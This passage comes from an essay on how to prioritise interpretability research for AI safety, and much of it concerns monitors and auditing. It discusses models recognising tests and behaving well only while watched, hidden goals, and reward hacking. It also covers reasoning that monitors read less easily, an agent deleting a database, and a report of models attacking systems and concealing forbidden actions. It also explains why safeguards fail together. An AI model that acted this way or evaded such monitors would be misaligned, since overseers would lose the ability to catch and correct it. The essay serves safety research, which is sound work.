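The recipe can also fail because nobody can get the right data. If all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital. Getting better data would mean moving sick patients, so removing the classifier's concept of the hospital could be much easier. An extreme case is a model that behaves well until it is certain it has a real opportunity to do damage. The right data may then be impossible to get, because any test might contain some sign that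 it is a test.

In the formula, these failures have a low detection rate before interpretability is used. That leaves more room for improvement but doesn't guarantee any. Detection of the hidden goal could have risen by 90 points, and interpretability raised it by 20. Behavioural tests are also easy to underestimate, as the scaffolded prompts in AuditBench showed.

This advice makes more sense for individual cases than for whole categories such as "reward hacking", which contain both obvious and well-hidden examples. The worked case seems to conflict with the advice, because reward hacking ranked first at equal harm although tests already caught 90% of it, but the extra 5% are hacks that the tests missed.

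### Problem first, method second

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now starts with a safety problem where its skills give it an advantage, and chooses a task on current models that measures progress. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting the model and reading its reasoning.

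Its main example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of research on them.

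The team's experience with SAEs is the best argument for this approach. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. When it tested the practical prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, the prediction mostly failed. The team then cut back its SAE research.

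Measurable tasks can also mislead researchers, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

The older demand that interpretability be useful to engineers requires stricter comparisons. Suppose two researchers want to fix a classifier that makes more mistakes on one ethnic group. One spends six months tracing the circuit responsible, while the other measures the error rates and retrains on better data in a week. If the two classifiers end up equally accurate and fair, tracing the circuit wasn't worth the extra time, however interesting it was. Supporters of this view want researchers to judge all tools, including those not called interpretability, by the same results, such as correct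 predictions about new inputs or successful edits to a model's behaviour.

This seems right for failures that researchers can observe. If a model has a goal that hasn't yet affected its behaviour, researchers have no error rate to compare, so they have to use planted faults and accept doubts about how realistic those faults are.

### The case for full understanding

Other researchers still want a complete account of how models work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an influential 2021 statement of this hope, which says that if researchers could reverse-engineer language models as programmers reverse-engineer software, they might explain current safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate the problems of models that don't exist yet. Only the first of these goals starts from a known failure, so setting priorities by ranking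 known failures will undervalue this research.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, is pursuing a mathematical version of the idea. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes ARC's hope to monitor training, detect structure as it forms in the model, and use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A developer would then train the model to lower the estimate.

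ARC's estimate is attractive because it wouldn't require even one example of the failure. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a billion requests. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure, but a widely used model will eventually handle a billion requests. If ARC's estimate worked, it could raise detection by close to 100 percentage points for the failures that matter most. That could justify the research even if its chance of success is small.

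Winer writes that ARC still needs, among other things, estimators that work on a wide range of computations. The estimate also requires a description of the inputs the model will receive, and it would be unreliable in any situation the description left out. For the CoinRun agent, someone would still have to think to include levels where the coin isn't next to the wall. And training a model to lower the estimate might teach it to exploit the estimate's errors.

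The Google DeepMind team doubts full understanding for other reasons. SAEs leave an approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing, and networks often compensate for disabled components. Agents also produce long sequences of randomly sampled text and tool calls, so there is far more to explain. The team still calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". It claims that an additional researcher will probably achieve more by working on a practical problem, but some people could still continue the ambitious work.

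Some newer evidence is more encouraging for the ambitious side. testingthewaters describes research in which Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons also seemed to have a single role. If this is true of frontier models, there may be much less to reverse-engineer than researchers had thought. But a failure that occurs once in a billion requests has almost no effect on average loss, so it could depend entirely on the activations that Goodfire removed.

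### Agents and weaker behavioural tests

The 2021 review that criticised unclear research questions also called for much more work on agents. It found surprisingly few papers on the subject and suggested that explaining agents might be the most important part of interpretability for people concerned about long-term risks. Agents raise questions that classifiers don't, such as what the agent is planning and how one action depends on earlier ones.

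Google DeepMind makes a similar complaint about models that reason in writing. Like feature attribution, most interpretability methods explain one token at a time, while the behaviour people worry about often takes thousands. One of the team's preferred remedies is to find the sentences that matter. Researchers cut the reasoning just before a sentence and have the model continue from there, perhaps 100 times. They then do the same from just after the sentence. The sentence's importance is

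*P*(outcome | text including the sentence) − *P*(outcome | text before it)

If a coding agent deletes the database in 5% of continuations sampled from before a sentence and 60% of those sampled from after it, the sentence's importance is 0.55. A researcher could then examine the activations at that sentence instead of across the whole transcript. Resampling needs no activations, so this is another case where a black-box method does much of the analysis.

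If few people have worked on agents, another researcher is likely to contribute more there, which supports the fourth premise. But the reason few people work on agents may be that current methods aren't suited to them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks, but in the year before the update it moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

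One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This could change the worked case a lot. Interpretability there caught half of the reward hacks that behavioural tests missed. If the tests' detection rate fell from 90% to 70% and interpretability still caught half of the rest, its added detection would rise from 5 percentage points to 15, and its value would triple from 0.5 to 1.5 without any improvement in the method. It might not still catch half, though, because reasoning that doesn't appear in text may also be harder to read from activations.

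Lindsey's other reasons include the need to investigate incidents, which is the diagnosis that the simple formula leaves out. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why and explain it publicly.

Two leading teams are moving in the same direction, which is some evidence that the direction is right. But they didn't reach their conclusions independently, since Google DeepMind's main example was the work of Lindsey's team. Both teams' priorities also reflect what AI companies need and have access to. A university researcher who can't see a frontier model's activations may do more good by improving methods on open models.

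### Failures missing from the list

A ranking can only include failures that someone has thought of. The 2016 list had no separate entry for goal misgeneralisation, and evaluation awareness became a serious problem only when models got good at recognising tests. Research that concentrates on the top of today's list could miss the next such problem.

The pragmatic programme leaves some room for exploration. Google DeepMind found SAEs disappointing when it already knew what to look for, but still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody expected. The best method for a known failure may therefore be a poor choice for finding unknown ones. The team also aims to limit exploratory projects to about two weeks, after which researchers should show that their findings help with a measurable task.

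Exploration can use transcripts instead of activations. Google DeepMind used language models to look for strange behaviour in transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training, and found evaluation awareness and unusual displays of emotion.

Setting aside a fixed share of effort for exploration is a cruder way to cover failures not on the list than giving them their own row in the ranking, but it is probably more honest. Researchers could estimate the added detection for that row by planting faults without telling auditors what kind to expect. But they would have to guess the frequency and harm, and someone could choose guesses that justify almost any budget.

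### Methods that haven't matured

Judging methods by their current results could also lead researchers to abandon a good method before it works. Critics of the pragmatic programme argue that nobody can plan the most important scientific breakthroughs by working backwards from their uses. Newton, for example, couldn't have predicted the uses of mechanics.

Activation verbalizers give this objection some support. Someone looking at the benchmarks in late 2025 might have concluded that reading activations adds little to an audit. But by May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer had helped agents in the auditing game and revealed unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

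But the verbalizer was a different method rather than a more mature SAE, and it was tested on an auditing task, as the pragmatic programme recommends. The case is better evidence for continuing research on activations than for persisting with any one technique.

A ranking can account for a method's immaturity by using expected future gains. Suppose a method adds nothing today but has a one-in-five chance of eventually adding 40 points of detection, for an expected gain of 8 points. For the hidden goal, at five times the harm, that gain is worth 0.4, almost as much as the existing method for reward hacking. But supporters of any failing method can claim a one-in-five chance, so they should have to say what result they expect by what date, and what result would make them stop.

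The gain also has to arrive in time. Google DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to work that would help within two to five. Someone who expects powerful AI to take much longer should be more patient.

Methods can also become less effective as models improve. Prefilling a model's answer worked well in AuditBench, but more capable models may recognise that they didn't write the prefilled text and answer more guardedly. A white-box method that is slightly worse today could deserve higher priority if it keeps working. To test this, researchers could train a model to recognise prefilled text and measure how much each method's success rate falls.

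### Safeguards that fail together

The formula treats each method separately, but developers use several safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the combined protection depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If ten safeguards each fail with a probability of 0.1, and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that probability is still 0.1, and a single safeguard with a failure probability of 0.01 would be a tenth as likely to fail as all ten together.

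Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often. They were discussing techniques for training and designing safe AI, but the same arithmetic applies to monitors. For two monitors,

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses | first misses)

Suppose a text monitor misses 10% of reward hacks. A second text monitor also misses 10%, including 80% of those the first one misses, so together they miss 8%. A probe misses 40% of hacks overall and half of those the first monitor misses, so the probe and the first monitor together miss 5%. The probe is the better addition, although it would score much worse than the second text monitor on a benchmark that tested each method alone.

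Google DeepMind calls tools that use a model's internals "decorrelated" from standard techniques. That is plausible, because a model can leave something out of its text without removing it from its activations. But a probe can miss the same things as a text monitor. If a language model labels the probe's training examples by reading transcripts, it will label any hacks it misses as honest work, and the probe will be trained to do the same.

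Some causes of failure affect every safeguard. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. One is that developers may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires. A company in a hurry could switch off both the probe and the text monitor. Another is a sudden jump in capabilities that makes several techniques inadequate at once.

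Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much particular monitors overlap. Researchers could measure this by running several monitors on the same confirmed failures and reporting how many cases all of them missed. Most papers report individual hit rates, which don't show this overlap.

### What the same effort could do elsewhere

A method can pass every test so far and still be a poor use of time. Barez and colleagues include opportunity costs among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies models' internal mechanisms. Accounting for them means dividing the value in the formula by the resources the research requires. Suppose the gain for the hidden goal is worth 1.0 and takes ten researchers a year, while the gain for reward hacking is worth 0.5 and takes two researchers a year. The hidden goal then returns 0.1 per researcher-year and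 reward hacking returns 0.25, which reverses the ranking again.

The alternatives include work outside interpretability. Google DeepMind calls "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline for using internals to change how models learn. Better behavioural tests also reduce what interpretability can add. If an easy improvement to the tests raised detection of reward hacking from 90% to 94%, and interpretability still caught half of the remaining cases, it would add 3 percentage points of detection instead of 5. The same effort could also go into simple precautions, such as making the user confirm deletions.

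Researchers can't always switch to the best alternative, though. Someone who has spent five years working with activations may be much better at building probes than at designing access controls. Google DeepMind advises interpretability researchers to choose problems where their skills are useful, even if the solution turns out not to involve interpretability. A student choosing a field or a funder gives up more by choosing a weaker method, because they haven't yet committed to one.
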